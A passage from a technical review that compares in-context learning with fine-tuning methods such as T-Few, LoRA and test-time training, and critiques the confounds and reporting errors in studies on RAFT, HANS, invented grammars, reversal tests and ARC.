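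The sum also leaves out the 100,000 steps of preparing the (IA)³ vectors, which process 200 times as many sequences as fine-tuning on one task and took about a day on four processors. This preparation is done once for all later tasks, so it adds little computation per task for a company with a thousand tasks, but a lot for someone with three who has to prepare the vectors from scratch.

### What the lead over GPT-3 measures

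On the datasets held out from T0's upstream training, Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 72.4% for T-Few, 66.9% for T0 with no examples, and 66.6% for the largest GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. T-Few beat GPT-3 by almost 6 points with a model one-sixteenth the size. They concluded that parameter-efficient fine-tuning is more accurate than in-context learning and requires less computation.

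The figure for T0 seems to be a mistake. The appendix lists eleven scores for each model, and the scores for T0 average 62.5%. The medians that Webson and colleagues originally published for T0 give the same average. For the other models, the appendix and the main results agree to within 0.2 points. Counting the three rounds of ANLI as one dataset gives 67.0%, so perhaps someone did that for T0 only.

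With the corrected figure, T0 without examples was 4 points behind GPT-3 with examples. All of that gap comes from HellaSwag, where T0 scored 33.7% and GPT-3 79.3%. T0's score there was low partly because its prompts contained instructions. Both models average 65.4% on the other ten scores, so T-Few's 7.5-point lead over GPT-3 on these equals its gain from adaptation.

T0 was in this position because of its upstream training. The T5 model it was built from averages 43.2% on the eleven scores with no examples. To match GPT-3 without upstream training, that model would have had to gain more than 23 points from a few dozen examples. GPT-3 had no such training, so comparing it with T-Few varies upstream training, model size and design, and adaptation method all at once.

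T5 and T0 share their size and pretraining, so their results should be easier to interpret:

| | No examples | Examples in the prompt | (IA)³ fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, before upstream training | 43.2% | 49.6% | not reported |
| T0, after upstream training | 62.5% | below its zero-shot score | 72.4% |

The methods can't be compared on one model because neither T5 nor T0 has usable scores for both. Liu and colleagues do not report fine-tuning T5 without upstream training. T0, whose upstream prompts contained no examples, did worse with examples than without, so its score can't represent ICL at its best. T5's ICL score also comes from an unusual version of ICL, in which the researchers saved memory by showing the model one example at a time and averaging the resulting predictions.

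Upstream training different from T0's can greatly improve ICL. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using the same prompts for both, on Banking77, a set of customer queries sorted into 77 classes. The instruction-tuned version did far better with 50 and with 70 examples per class, and the base version was near chance with one to five. A fairer comparison for T-Few would therefore have been a model trained on T0's upstream tasks and also on using examples in a prompt.

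The comparison favoured GPT-3 in one respect. T-Few's scores are medians over many prompt wordings. GPT-3's scores, copied from Brown and colleagues because running the model again would have cost too much, come from a single prompt per dataset. Webson and colleagues tested GPT-3 on RTE with ten wordings and no examples in the prompt. The published wording scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53.0%, close to guessing. GPT-3's median over wordings might well have been lower than 66.6%, though examples in the prompt may make the wording matter less.

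### How much the recipe was fitted to the test

The held-out datasets also influenced the design of T-Few. Liu and colleagues developed the recipe on the three-billion-parameter T0, comparing its ingredients on the same eleven scores that they later used to test it on a larger model. They tried nine other PEFT methods in these comparisons before adopting (IA)³.

Choosing the highest-scoring method probably inflated the result only slightly. On the smaller model, (IA)³ averaged 64.6%, full-parameter fine-tuning 63.3% and LoRA 62.8%. With scores this close, choosing a method that came top by chance might add a point or so, while adaptation improved the larger T0 by nearly 10 points.

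The same trials also show that whether PEFT works can depend on the method chosen. Prompt tuning, which trains a few artificial "words" placed in front of the input, averaged at best about 53%. The smaller T0 averages 51.6% with no examples, so prompt tuning barely improved it. Earlier researchers had got good results from the method, but Liu and colleagues could not reproduce them despite trying various settings. If they had tested only prompt tuning, they might have concluded that a few dozen examples are too few for PEFT.

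They also removed parts of the finished recipe to see how much each contributed. According to the main text, accuracy falls by 1.6 points without the preparation of the vectors, by 4.1 without the two extra losses, and by 2.5 without either. The last figure is 2.7 in the full results. Oddly, accuracy falls less when both parts are removed than when only the losses are.

| | Average of eleven scores | Average without HellaSwag |
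|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 72.4 | 72.9 |
| Vectors not prepared on upstream tasks | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| No extra losses | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| Neither | 69.7 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3 with examples | 66.6 | 65.4 |

Preparing the vectors raised the average score by 1.6 points when the extra losses were present but lowered it by 1.4 when they weren't, although the paper describes each ingredient as improving the average consistently. The losses alone added 1.1 points, nearly all from HellaSwag. Scores on single datasets often varied by several points between example sets, so some of these differences may be noise.

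T-Few would still have beaten GPT-3 by 3 points with a standard loss and without pre-training its added vectors, so its lead did not depend on training objectives that ICL could not use.

### RAFT

T-Few's results on RAFT address the worry that its recipe was fitted to the test. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) collects eleven text-classification tasks that someone might otherwise give to a research assistant, such as deciding whether a sentence from a medical case report describes a drug's side effect, or picking out clauses in terms of service that may be unfair to consumers. Each task comes with written instructions and 50 randomly drawn labelled examples, but no validation set. Developers submit predictions for a larger test set, whose labels the organisers keep private.

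Liu and colleagues applied their recipe with the same settings as before, except on Banking77, one of the RAFT tasks. Its 77 classes made the unlikelihood loss use too much memory, so they turned that loss off. They also listed the possible labels in the input. The task has only 50 examples, so at least 27 classes have none.

| | RAFT average | Banking77 | Hate speech in tweets | Unfair terms of service |
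|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few | 75.8 | 69.5 | 58.6 | 75.0 |
| Crowd workers | 73.5 | 60.7 | 72.2 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3 with examples | 62.7 | 29.9 | 52.6 | 57.4 |

These figures are macro-averaged F1 scores, the metric RAFT uses, although Liu and colleagues call them accuracies. Macro-averaging takes the mean of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

They describe T-Few as the first method to outperform humans on the benchmark. To measure human performance, Alex and colleagues gave crowd workers the same instructions and examples and took the most common of five workers' answers for each item. T-Few beat the workers on seven tasks and lost on four. The workers labelled only 100 items per task, so their average has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points if F1 varies about as much as accuracy does. T-Few's lead of 2.3 points is not quite statistically significant.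 Several tasks also require legal, medical or other specialist knowledge, and specialists would presumably have scored higher.

The lead over GPT-3 is much larger, at 13 points, and still about 10 without Banking77. Alex and colleagues gave GPT-3 the instructions, chose the examples most similar to each test item, and used cross-validation on the 50 examples to decide how many to include, so careless prompting does not explain the gap. But they had to cut long texts to fit GPT-3's prompt limit, and on some tasks it received only fragments of articles that a person would have read in full. Models that accept longer prompts no longer have this problem.

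In-context learning raised GPT-3's average score on RAFT from 29.2 without examples to 62.7 with them. The score without examples was below the 33.1 for always giving the most common label. T-Few's RAFT result comes without a zero-shot score for T0, so the gain from fine-tuning is unknown and could be smaller than GPT-3's gain from examples.

RAFT therefore avoids evaluating a recipe on the same test used to tune it, but the base models still differ. Two other leading entries, PET (69.6) and SetFit (66.9), fine-tune models other than T0 and also beat GPT-3. SetFit's model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, is about 1,600 times smaller than GPT-3. T0's upstream training can't explain these methods' success, but their base models were also trained differently from GPT-3.

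Liu and colleagues write that RAFT's test labels aren't public, but Alex and colleagues note that developers can find the labels for nine of the eleven tasks elsewhere, and ask them not to look. None of the eleven datasets is in T0's upstream mixture, but the mixture includes other datasets for sorting text by topic and sentiment. So for some RAFT tasks, such as spotting complaints in tweets, the dataset is held out but the type of task may not be.

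### Later comparisons

Using the same model for both methods removes the base-model confound. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does In-Context Learning Help Prompt Tuning?*, did this with three models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on tasks such as turning questions into database queries and describing tables in words. They report that prompt tuning consistently outperformed in-context learning (ICL). On Spider, the database task, the best ICL result was 5.0% exact matches, compared with 35.5% for prompt tuning.

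But the two methods used very different amounts of data. Prompt tuning trained on between 7,000 and 120,761 labelled examples per task, while in-context learning used one to three in the prompt. The researchers chose most of those from the full training set for their similarity to the test item, so in-context learning benefited indirectly from the other labels. The study therefore replaces one confound with another, and is little help in choosing between the methods when only 41 examples are available.

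One exception to the consistent win was ToTTo, a task of describing table entries, where ICL with three similar examples scored 41.3 on a measure of overlap with reference sentences and prompt tuning scored 36.3. Sun and colleagues attribute ICL's higher score to tables that appear in both the training and test data. When the prompt included a close enough example, the model could often copy its sentence and change the details, such as the name and dates in a sentence about a governor of South Carolina.

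In the most useful recent comparison, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) also gave ICL and fine-tuning the same examples. They tested both methods with the same Gemma 2 models, from Google, on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that was difficult for language models in 2022. To choose the fine-tuning settings without extra labels, they scored the model on each example before training on it, a method related to minimum description length. For ICL, they reported the best score across different numbers of examples in the prompt, which if anything favours ICL.

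| Nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 | 30 examples | Usually 150 examples |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | 57.1% | 56.6% |
| LoRA | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| LoRA, trained and tested with examples in the prompt | 67.6% | 78.9% |

With 30 examples, LoRA's 2-point lead is about the size of the margin of error reported for similar results. T-Few's clear advantage over GPT-3 shrinks to nearly a tie when the model and labels are the same. With 150 examples, LoRA is well ahead because ICL gained nothing from the extra examples. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) also reports that LoRA keeps improving between 16 and 256 training examples. T-Few's median of 41 examples may therefore be near the point where LoRA becomes the better choice, at least for models without T0's preparation.

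The two methods can also be combined, as the last row of the table shows. Bornschein and colleagues fine-tuned the model on prompts that contained examples, and kept examples in the prompt at test time. This beat either method alone by more than 8 points at both sizes. It requires a training run and a longer prompt, but in a smaller trial most of the benefit came from the first example in the prompt, so the prompt need not be very long.

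These experiments control the model, the labels and the tuning, but not the model's earlier exposure to the tasks. BIG-Bench Hard had been public for about two years when Gemma 2 came out, so Gemma 2's training data may have included its tasks. T0's developers knew which tasks they had left out of upstream training. Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by holding one kind of task out of a known upstream mixture, including prompts with and without examples in that mixture, and then adapting the resulting model to the held-out task by both in-context learning and parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

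Some newer comparisons again confound the method with the model. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) reports that SetFit or LoRA had caught up with ICL by ten examples per class on both datasets where it tested ICL. But the ICL results come from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while SetFit adapted a much smaller text encoder, so the comparison can't show which method makes better use of the examples. The result is still a useful practical guide, particularly since ICL was the slowest method on the one dataset where the study timed them all, at about 49 seconds against several seconds of training for the others.

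*No Time Like the Present* (2026) avoids that problem in a setting closer to current use, where a model acts as an agent over many steps. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B the same summary text either in its prompt or through a LoRA update. It succeeded 49.3% of the time with the text in the prompt, 54.3% with the update, and 51.4% with neither. They suggest that in long episodes newer observations crowd out the summary in the prompt, whereas an update to the weights persists.

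The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The three percentages correspond exactly to 69, 76 and 72 successes in 140 games, the number the researchers used in another test. If this test also used 140 games, a difference of seven could easily be due to chance. The text was also a summary rather than a set of labelled examples, so the result bears on in-context learning only by analogy.

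Other researchers combine the two approaches. When a model reads examples in a prompt, it computes keys and values for them, the same quantities that (IA)³ rescales. The method in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) starts from what the model has computed from the examples and improves it by training, with the model's own weights frozen. It did better than prompt tuning and related methods that trained the same number of parameters, and better than the LoRA variants in the same study. The examples evidently gave training a better starting point, and anyone who has already stored their keys and values for ICL can reuse them for this training.

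## The same model and the same examples, learned in context or by fine-tuning

Comparing in-context learning (ICL) and fine-tuning on the same model and examples helps isolate the effect of the method. Differences can also come from other choices, such as how the researchers picked the settings, how they scored the answers, or what they asked the model to do with the examples. Some controlled studies have found that fine-tuning generalises better, some that ICL does, and some that the two perform equally well. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests required.

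### Conditions for a fair comparison

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, their study of artificial languages, Ghosh, Gummadi, Terzi and colleagues set three conditions for a fair comparison:

- The task needs an exact definition and no written instructions, which some models might follow better than others.
- Both methods get the same training and test data, and each runs at its best settings.
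- The score means the same thing for both methods.

The condition about scores is the least obvious. Suppose a tester puts 32 strings of digits in a prompt, and the model then gives a high probability to a correct new string. The model may have learned the rules behind the strings, or only that this prompt consists of digits, which would make incorrect strings more probable too. Fine-tuning shifts probabilities in its own way, so comparing the raw probability of correct strings under the two methods reveals little. A better test is whether the model, under each method, gives correct strings a higher probability than slightly wrong ones.

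Ghosh and colleagues' criticism that an earlier comparison by Mosbach and colleagues failed this condition seems unfair. Mosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right label a higher probability than the wrong one, and Ghosh and colleagues use the same rule when they rerun one of that study's tasks.

The older study is weaker at giving the two methods equal resources, which is also the hardest condition to meet. Using the same 16 examples for both methods doesn't make their resources equal if researchers also use other labels to choose settings for one of them. Computation is even harder to match because the methods need it at different stages, so Ghosh and colleagues match only the data.

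### Sentence pairs that expose a shortcut

By 2023, several studies had suggested that fine-tuned models relied on shortcuts and that in-context learning was more robust. A typical shortcut is to predict that one sentence entails another whenever the second reuses the words of the first. The HANS dataset exposes this with pairs like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". Mosbach and colleagues used the part of HANS that targets this shortcut. Half of its pairs are entailments, so a model that always predicts entailment scores 50%.

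They used seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. They adapted the models to one of two entailment datasets, RTE or MNLI without its neutral pairs, and then tested them on HANS. For each model size, they drew ten sets of 16 examples, with equal numbers of each label. For in-context learning, they put the 16 examples in the prompt, and for fine-tuning, they trained the model on them for 40 passes.

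ICL scored close to 50% on HANS in all the models up to 6.7 billion parameters. In the largest model, it averaged 60.5% with examples from RTE and 56.7% with examples from MNLI. The table shows fine-tuning's lead over ICL on HANS in the same model, in percentage points. The lead depends on how the researchers chose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during fine-tuning.

| OPT model | RTE examples, checkpoint with best RTE score | RTE examples, checkpoint with best HANS score | MNLI examples, checkpoint with best MNLI score | MNLI examples, checkpoint with best HANS score |
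|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Fine-tuning beat in-context learning or came within 2 points of it at every model size. A fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters did slightly better than the 30-billion-parameter model with in-context learning. Fine-tuning on a few examples therefore does not inherently make a model rely on shortcuts.

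Fine-tuning's large leads at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters are less impressive than they look, because ICL was at or near chance in those models. The leads show that fine-tuning starts to work at a smaller size than ICL. Both methods clearly work only at 30 billion parameters, where the result depends on the choice of checkpoint.

### Choosing a checkpoint takes labels

Choosing the checkpoint with the best HANS score uses the test labels to improve the test result. The comparison included no such selection for ICL, which has no checkpoints, but a tester could choose the best of several prompts in the same way. Among the ten sets of examples, the best ICL score on HANS was 65.4% for RTE and 72.3% for MNLI, or 5 and 16 points above the averages. If ICL prompts had also been selected by their HANS scores, fine-tuning's leads of 6 and 10 points at 30 billion parameters might have disappeared.

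Choosing a checkpoint by its RTE or MNLI score is fairer, since it uses no HANS data, but it requires a whole validation set, which has far more than 16 labels. Taking the last checkpoint requires no extra labels. With this rule, some models did well on HANS after training on RTE, but most did poorly after training on MNLI.

Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method of selecting checkpoints was unrealistic, and they tested one that needs fewer labels. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on 128 examples and scored its checkpoints on only 50 random HANS items. Those scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores on the full set, so 50 items are enough to find a good checkpoint. However, 50 labels is about three times the 16 examples each method got in the main comparison, and HANS items are the kind that distinguish the shortcut from the rule. Putting a few of them in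 the prompt might have helped ICL as well.

The choice of when to stop training matters so much because a model's behaviour can change abruptly. In some runs, accuracy on HANS changed sharply after about 75 steps, so stopping slightly earlier or later could lead to opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning teaches a shortcut.

The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning outperforms ICL in the largest model, on both familiar and unfamiliar data, is too strong. Even with the checkpoint that scored best on the original task, fine-tuning was only 1 point ahead of ICL on RTE and 6 points behind on MNLI.

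The weaker claim, that fine-tuning generalises about as well as ICL, has better support. Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with five models from Pythia, another family whose models share pretraining data, and chose checkpoints by RTE score. Fine-tuning beat ICL on HANS by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and by 6 points at 12 billion, and tied with it at 2.8 billion. With OPT, LoRA performed very similarly to training all the weights. More examples also helped the larger models on HANS, but the smallest models improved only on the task they were trained on.

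Their third dataset, on paraphrases, was of little use for comparing the methods. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models, and fewer than half of the ICL models, did better than always giving the most common answer.

### Learning an invented grammar

With public datasets, contamination is a risk, and it is hard to say exactly which inputs belong to the same task. Ghosh and colleagues avoid both problems by inventing languages. Each has a grammar, a set of rules that builds strings from smaller parts. In one of them, the smallest parts are short runs of digits:

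| Part | Possible forms |
|---|---|
| A | 3 1 or 1 2 3 |
| B | 6 5 or 6 4 5 |
| C | 9 8 7 or 8 7 |

Other rules set the order of these parts. For example, B, C and A can form the block 6 5 9 8 7 3 1. A full string joins five or eight blocks. There are about four million five-block strings alone, so memorising the examples is not enough.

To test a model, the researchers compared its loss on valid strings with its loss on invalid ones, each made by adding, deleting or replacing a single token in a valid string. For example, changing the last digit of the block above gives 6 5 9 8 7 3 2, which the grammar never produces. A program checked that each edited string was invalid. The score is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

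The researchers tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. Each model learned from 1 to 1,024 strings, though for ICL the prompt limit could cap the number. For fine-tuning, they used the best result from up to 50 training passes. For ICL, they tried repeating the examples in the prompt up to 16 times and used the best result, but repetition only made the results worse. They therefore had more settings to choose from for fine-tuning, which may have helped its results slightly.

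Given enough strings (512, for example), fine-tuning brought every model's AUC above 0.99. ICL varied much more between models, with average AUC at up to 32 strings ranging from 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families to 0.59 for Llama 3. With ICL, Llama-2-7B did much better than the newer Llama-3.1-8B. On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning did better than ICL in most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. ICL came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

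The choice of model can therefore decide the outcome of such a study. Even if each used the same model and examples for both methods, a researcher who tested only Mistral-7B would report nearly a tie, and one who tested only Llama-3.1-8B would report a large win for fine-tuning.

### What changes in an out-of-distribution test

Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the altered languages. Fine-tuning and ICL performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

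This tie is weaker evidence about generalisation than it seems. One of the changes replaced 1 2 3 with 1 3 2. A model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would treat 1 3 2 as an error, and it could not have learned from its examples that the rule would change. The test measures how much knowing one grammar helps with a similar one. In HANS, by contrast, the sentences are unusual but the definition of entailment stays the same, so a model that has learned the rule should do well.

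Ghosh and colleagues also reran the comparison on MNLI, using text from a different genre as the out-of-distribution test. Fine-tuning beat ICL on both familiar and new genres, unlike in the artificial languages. They take this as evidence that public datasets don't separate familiar and unfamiliar tasks clearly enough. Fine-tuning's advantage may also carry over because a change of genre doesn't change the rule. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that Qwen-2.5-7B, which did much better than the other models, had trained on MNLI.

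Invented data ensure that a model hasn't seen the answers, but they can put ICL at a disadvantage. When the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that had barely occurred in pretraining, Qwen-2.5-7B did much worse with ICL, while fine-tuning was much less affected. Fine-tuning can adjust how the model represents an unfamiliar token, but ICL has to use the representation learned in pretraining. Tests that use rare or meaningless symbols may therefore underestimate how well ICL would do on ordinary text.

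The study covers only one class of grammar and only full-parameter fine-tuning, with one fixed learning rate per model family.

### Equal accuracy with different biases

In-context learning and fine-tuning can also reach the same accuracy without learning the same rule. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama3-8B pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted as points on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels, and the angle of that line defines the task. The model received the same examples in the same order under both methods, up to 200 per label, and the researchers then tested it on all 10,000 pairs.

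The model learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy with both methods, but it made different mistakes. With ICL, it was biased towards a simpler rule based on which of the two numbers is larger, equivalent to a line at 45 degrees. When the true line was at 30 degrees, the model's answers implied a steeper one, and when it was at 60 degrees, a shallower one. The model also tended to reuse a label for new pairs that shared a number with an example. With fine-tuning, it had similar biases, but the one towards 45 degrees was weaker.

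The order of the examples could make ICL fail completely. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model continued the alternation and gave every new pair the same label, whatever its numbers. This happened even though the prompt contained equal numbers of both labels and all the information needed to find the line. Longer and less regular patterns had little effect.

Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each input. After fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers formed two opposite groups, one for each label. With ICL, the activations kept more of the differences between inputs. LoRA reduced this loss of detail but did not remove it. The researchers suggest that the loss could explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises less well from few examples. However, fine-tuning generalised about as well as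 ICL on their own task, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

The biases also appeared in Qwen3-8B and in two larger Gemma 3 models, though several newer models learned the task less well than Llama3-8B. A test covering only part of the grid could have favoured either method.

### Facts learned in one direction

In the studies above, the model had to apply a rule to new inputs. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) instead gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of facts and tested whether it could use them in new ways (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*).

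One of their tests uses invented celebrities from earlier research on the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" to fail when asked who B is. For example, the model might be trained on sentences saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, always with her name first. The test gives the description, and the model chooses between her name and three wrong ones. For another group of celebrities, the training data include sentences in both orders. The training set has 3,600 examples in all.

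The model answered nearly every question correctly with the whole training set in its prompt, but almost none after ordinary fine-tuning. Random guessing would have got a quarter right. Fine-tuning had taught the model to always prefer names that came at the end of a sentence in training, and the correct names never had. If all the wrong options had also been names that came first, its score might have been closer to chance.

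Fine-tuning did about as well as in-context learning once the researchers added inferences to the original training data. They produced these by prompting a language model to rephrase the training sentences, reverse them and draw conclusions from several documents together. The method needs more computation before training but no new facts.

But the prompt that generated the inferences contained examples of reversals, so the researchers had shown the model which kind of inference to make. Fine-tuning then trained the model on many of the facts in the direction the test required. This is a useful way to add knowledge to a model, but it does not show that fine-tuning itself got better at reversing facts.

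The advantage of ICL was smaller in some of the other tests:

- **Comparisons between nonsense words.** After reading that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. ICL had a noticeable but smaller lead.
- **Syllogisms.** The model had to combine two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning did better than chance, but ICL did much better.
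- **A network of 110 categories.** The researchers replaced real animals, objects and properties with nonsense words and described them in 2,200 short documents. ICL had a moderate overall lead. When the training data gave only a category's parent, both methods struggled to infer its properties.

Fine-tuned models answered some reversed questions correctly in the category network, probably because they could use related facts to find the answer. A model that has learned both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may connect eagles with birds through their wings, without having reversed the first statement.

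For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only a random eighth of the documents used for fine-tuning, because the model did worse with longer prompts. Some facts appeared in more than one document, but the smaller sample probably still put ICL at a disadvantage. Nonsense words may have done so too, since ICL's score fell sharply when nonsense names replaced the celebrities' names.

All the results come from one model family. With a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms. The researchers did not test reasoning models.

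### Why the findings don't contradict each other

Fine-tuning on entailment examples trains a model to do what the test requires, which is to read a sentence pair and give a label. Fine-tuning on the celebrity sentences trains it to produce a description after a name, but the test requires a name after a description. The two probabilities are related by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{description}) = \frac{P(\text{description} \mid \text{name})\,P(\text{name})}{P(\text{description})}$$

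If a model's probabilities were consistent, making a description more likely after a name would also make the name more likely after the description. Training does not enforce this consistency, so adjusting the weights to raise the first probability may not raise the second.

With ICL, the original sentence is in the prompt when the model answers. The model can match the description in the question to the one in that sentence and find the name beside it. It has done many such lookups, in either direction, during pretraining. ICL's success on reversals therefore shows that information in the prompt is easier to use flexibly, but not that ICL is better at working out a rule from labelled examples.

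Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Latent learning*. They argue that training teaches a model what is useful for the current task but not what might be useful later. Part of their remedy is to store past experiences and retrieve them into the prompt when relevant.

*New News* (2025), which studies how to teach models news, also reports a gap between fine-tuning and ICL in models of several sizes. The best remedy was to have the model write questions and answers about the news and then train on those. But the model learned almost nothing when the researchers left a prefix of context in the prompt during this training. If the context already makes the answers easy to predict, training has little error left to correct. Lampinen and colleagues suspected a similar effect when they found that splitting documents into separate sentences improved training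 on the added inferences.

But the kind of task doesn't explain everything. Lampinen and colleagues also invented "derivatoids", a procedure that transforms mathematical expressions by rules resembling differentiation. For example, it turns sin into "meep" and 35^x into x^35. The model learned from a few worked examples and was tested on new combinations of functions. As in the entailment and grammar studies, the model had to learn a rule that maps inputs to outputs, yet ICL generally did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Fine-tuning improved with more examples, while ICL stayed about the same.

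The model may account for part of the difference, since Gemini 1.5 Flash is probably much better at ICL than the OPT models were. The score may also matter because it measured overlap with the correct expression. An answer in the right form could therefore earn partial credit even if the model applied some of the rules wrongly.

### Temporary training on the prompt's own examples

Test-time training uses the same examples in both ways, by updating the weights and by keeping the examples in the prompt. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tested it on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard with Llama 3.1 8B and ten examples per task. The method has four steps:

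1. Leave out one of the ten examples and put the other nine in a prompt, with the omitted example's input as the question. Its known answer is the target.
2. Do this for different omitted examples and in many different orders, which turns ten examples into a much larger set of practice prompts.
3. Train a LoRA adapter on these prompts for a few dozen steps. The loss covers the answer to the question and the answers to the examples in the prompt.
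4. Put all ten examples in the prompt, add a real test question, and let the model answer with the adapter in place. Discard the adapter once the task is finished.

| Use of the ten examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 40.9% |
| ICL | 50.5% |
| Fine-tuning on each example separately | 51.5% |
| Test-time training, with loss on the final answer only | 54.4% |
| Test-time training, without reordering the examples | 55.7% |
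| Test-time training, full method | 57.8% |

Fine-tuning on separate examples beat ICL by only 1 point, which is within the margin of error and similar to the near-tie Bornschein and colleagues found with 30 examples. Test-time training beat ICL by 7.3 points with the same model and the same ten examples in the prompt, so ICL alone must have left some useful information in the examples unused.

Results varied widely across the 27 tasks. Twelve improved by at least 2 points, two got worse by at least 2, and the other 13 changed by less. The largest gains, between 20 and 50 points, were on tasks such as completing sequences of brackets and choosing a humorous change to a name. Accuracy on evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The researchers suggest test-time training helps more with structured patterns than with step-by-step calculation, but they say the reason for the differences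 is still an open question.

They also tuned the learning rate, the number of training steps and two LoRA settings. Plain ICL has none of these settings, so some of the 7.3 points may come from this tuning.

### How much ICL leaves unused

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, provide a way to measure what ICL fails to use. They define a method's gain as the number of bits it saves in encoding the correct answers, compared with the same model without examples. A higher probability for the right answer means fewer bits. The average gain has three parts:

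$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = \underbrace{I(Q;Z)}_{\text{information stored}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(P_Q \,\|\, p_0)}_{\text{prior repair}} - \underbrace{\text{dec}}_{\text{decoding loss}}$$

Z is what the method retains from the examples, in the model's processed prompt or in its changed weights, and Q is the correct answer to a new question. The first part is how much information Z gives about Q. The second part, prior repair, is what the model can gain by correcting its general expectations about answers. For example, it may learn that the answers in this task are always True or False. P_Q is the true distribution of answers, and p₀ is the distribution the model originally expected. The third part is what the model loses by using Z imperfectly.

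If all the examples fit in the prompt, ICL has access to everything in them, so fine-tuning on the same examples can't store more information. Prior repair is the same for both methods. Any advantage for fine-tuning must therefore come from ICL's decoding loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}_{\text{fine-tuning}} - \text{gain}_{\text{ICL}}] \le \text{dec}_{\text{ICL}}$$

Fine-tuning's measured lead is therefore a minimum estimate of how much information in the examples ICL leaves unused. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Chlon and Huang put this at no less than 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. They attribute it to the model's failure to correct its prior from the prompt. So what ICL leaves unused may be fairly simple, such as the general style of the answers, rather than a subtle rule in the examples.

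The formula applies to bits, so we can't use it to directly convert the 7.3-point gain in accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard. But here too, it is unclear whether test-time training taught the model the rules of the tasks or only what kind of answer each task requires.

### Test-time training on ARC

The best-known results of test-time training are on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle has two to seven examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The solver gets two attempts, and only an exact answer counts.

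Akyürek and colleagues added several steps for ARC. They first fine-tuned the models on many artificial puzzles. During test-time training, they made more practice examples by rotating and flipping the grids and swapping colours. To answer a puzzle, the model solved several transformed versions, and the researchers reversed the transformations and took a vote.

Test-time training raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 80 puzzles from 5% to 29%. (The paper also gives 29 as the number of puzzles solved, which would be 36% of the 80.) Test-time training and voting together raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the full public validation set from 18.3% to 47.1%. With another team's fine-tuned model, the same procedure reached 53.0%.

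These gains are much larger than on BIG-Bench Hard, but they are weaker evidence of how well ICL uses its examples. Without the transformations, the small model solved 55% fewer puzzles. The transformations add information missing from the examples, namely that a rotated puzzle still follows a consistent rule. Training on each example separately, without the others in the prompt, reduced the number solved by 38%, so the format of the training evidently matters as well as its content.

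The researchers used the 80 puzzles to tune their settings, and the public puzzles may have been in the models' pretraining data. Their best system, which also wrote programs to solve puzzles, scored about 62% on the public set but 47.5% on a set with hidden answers. They suggest the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data.

The model in this study answered directly, without reasoning first. The paper's comparison lists 82.8% on the public set for OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering. Test-time training therefore shows what direct answers from a prompt can miss, but a model that reasons might recover some of that from the same prompt, without any weight updates.

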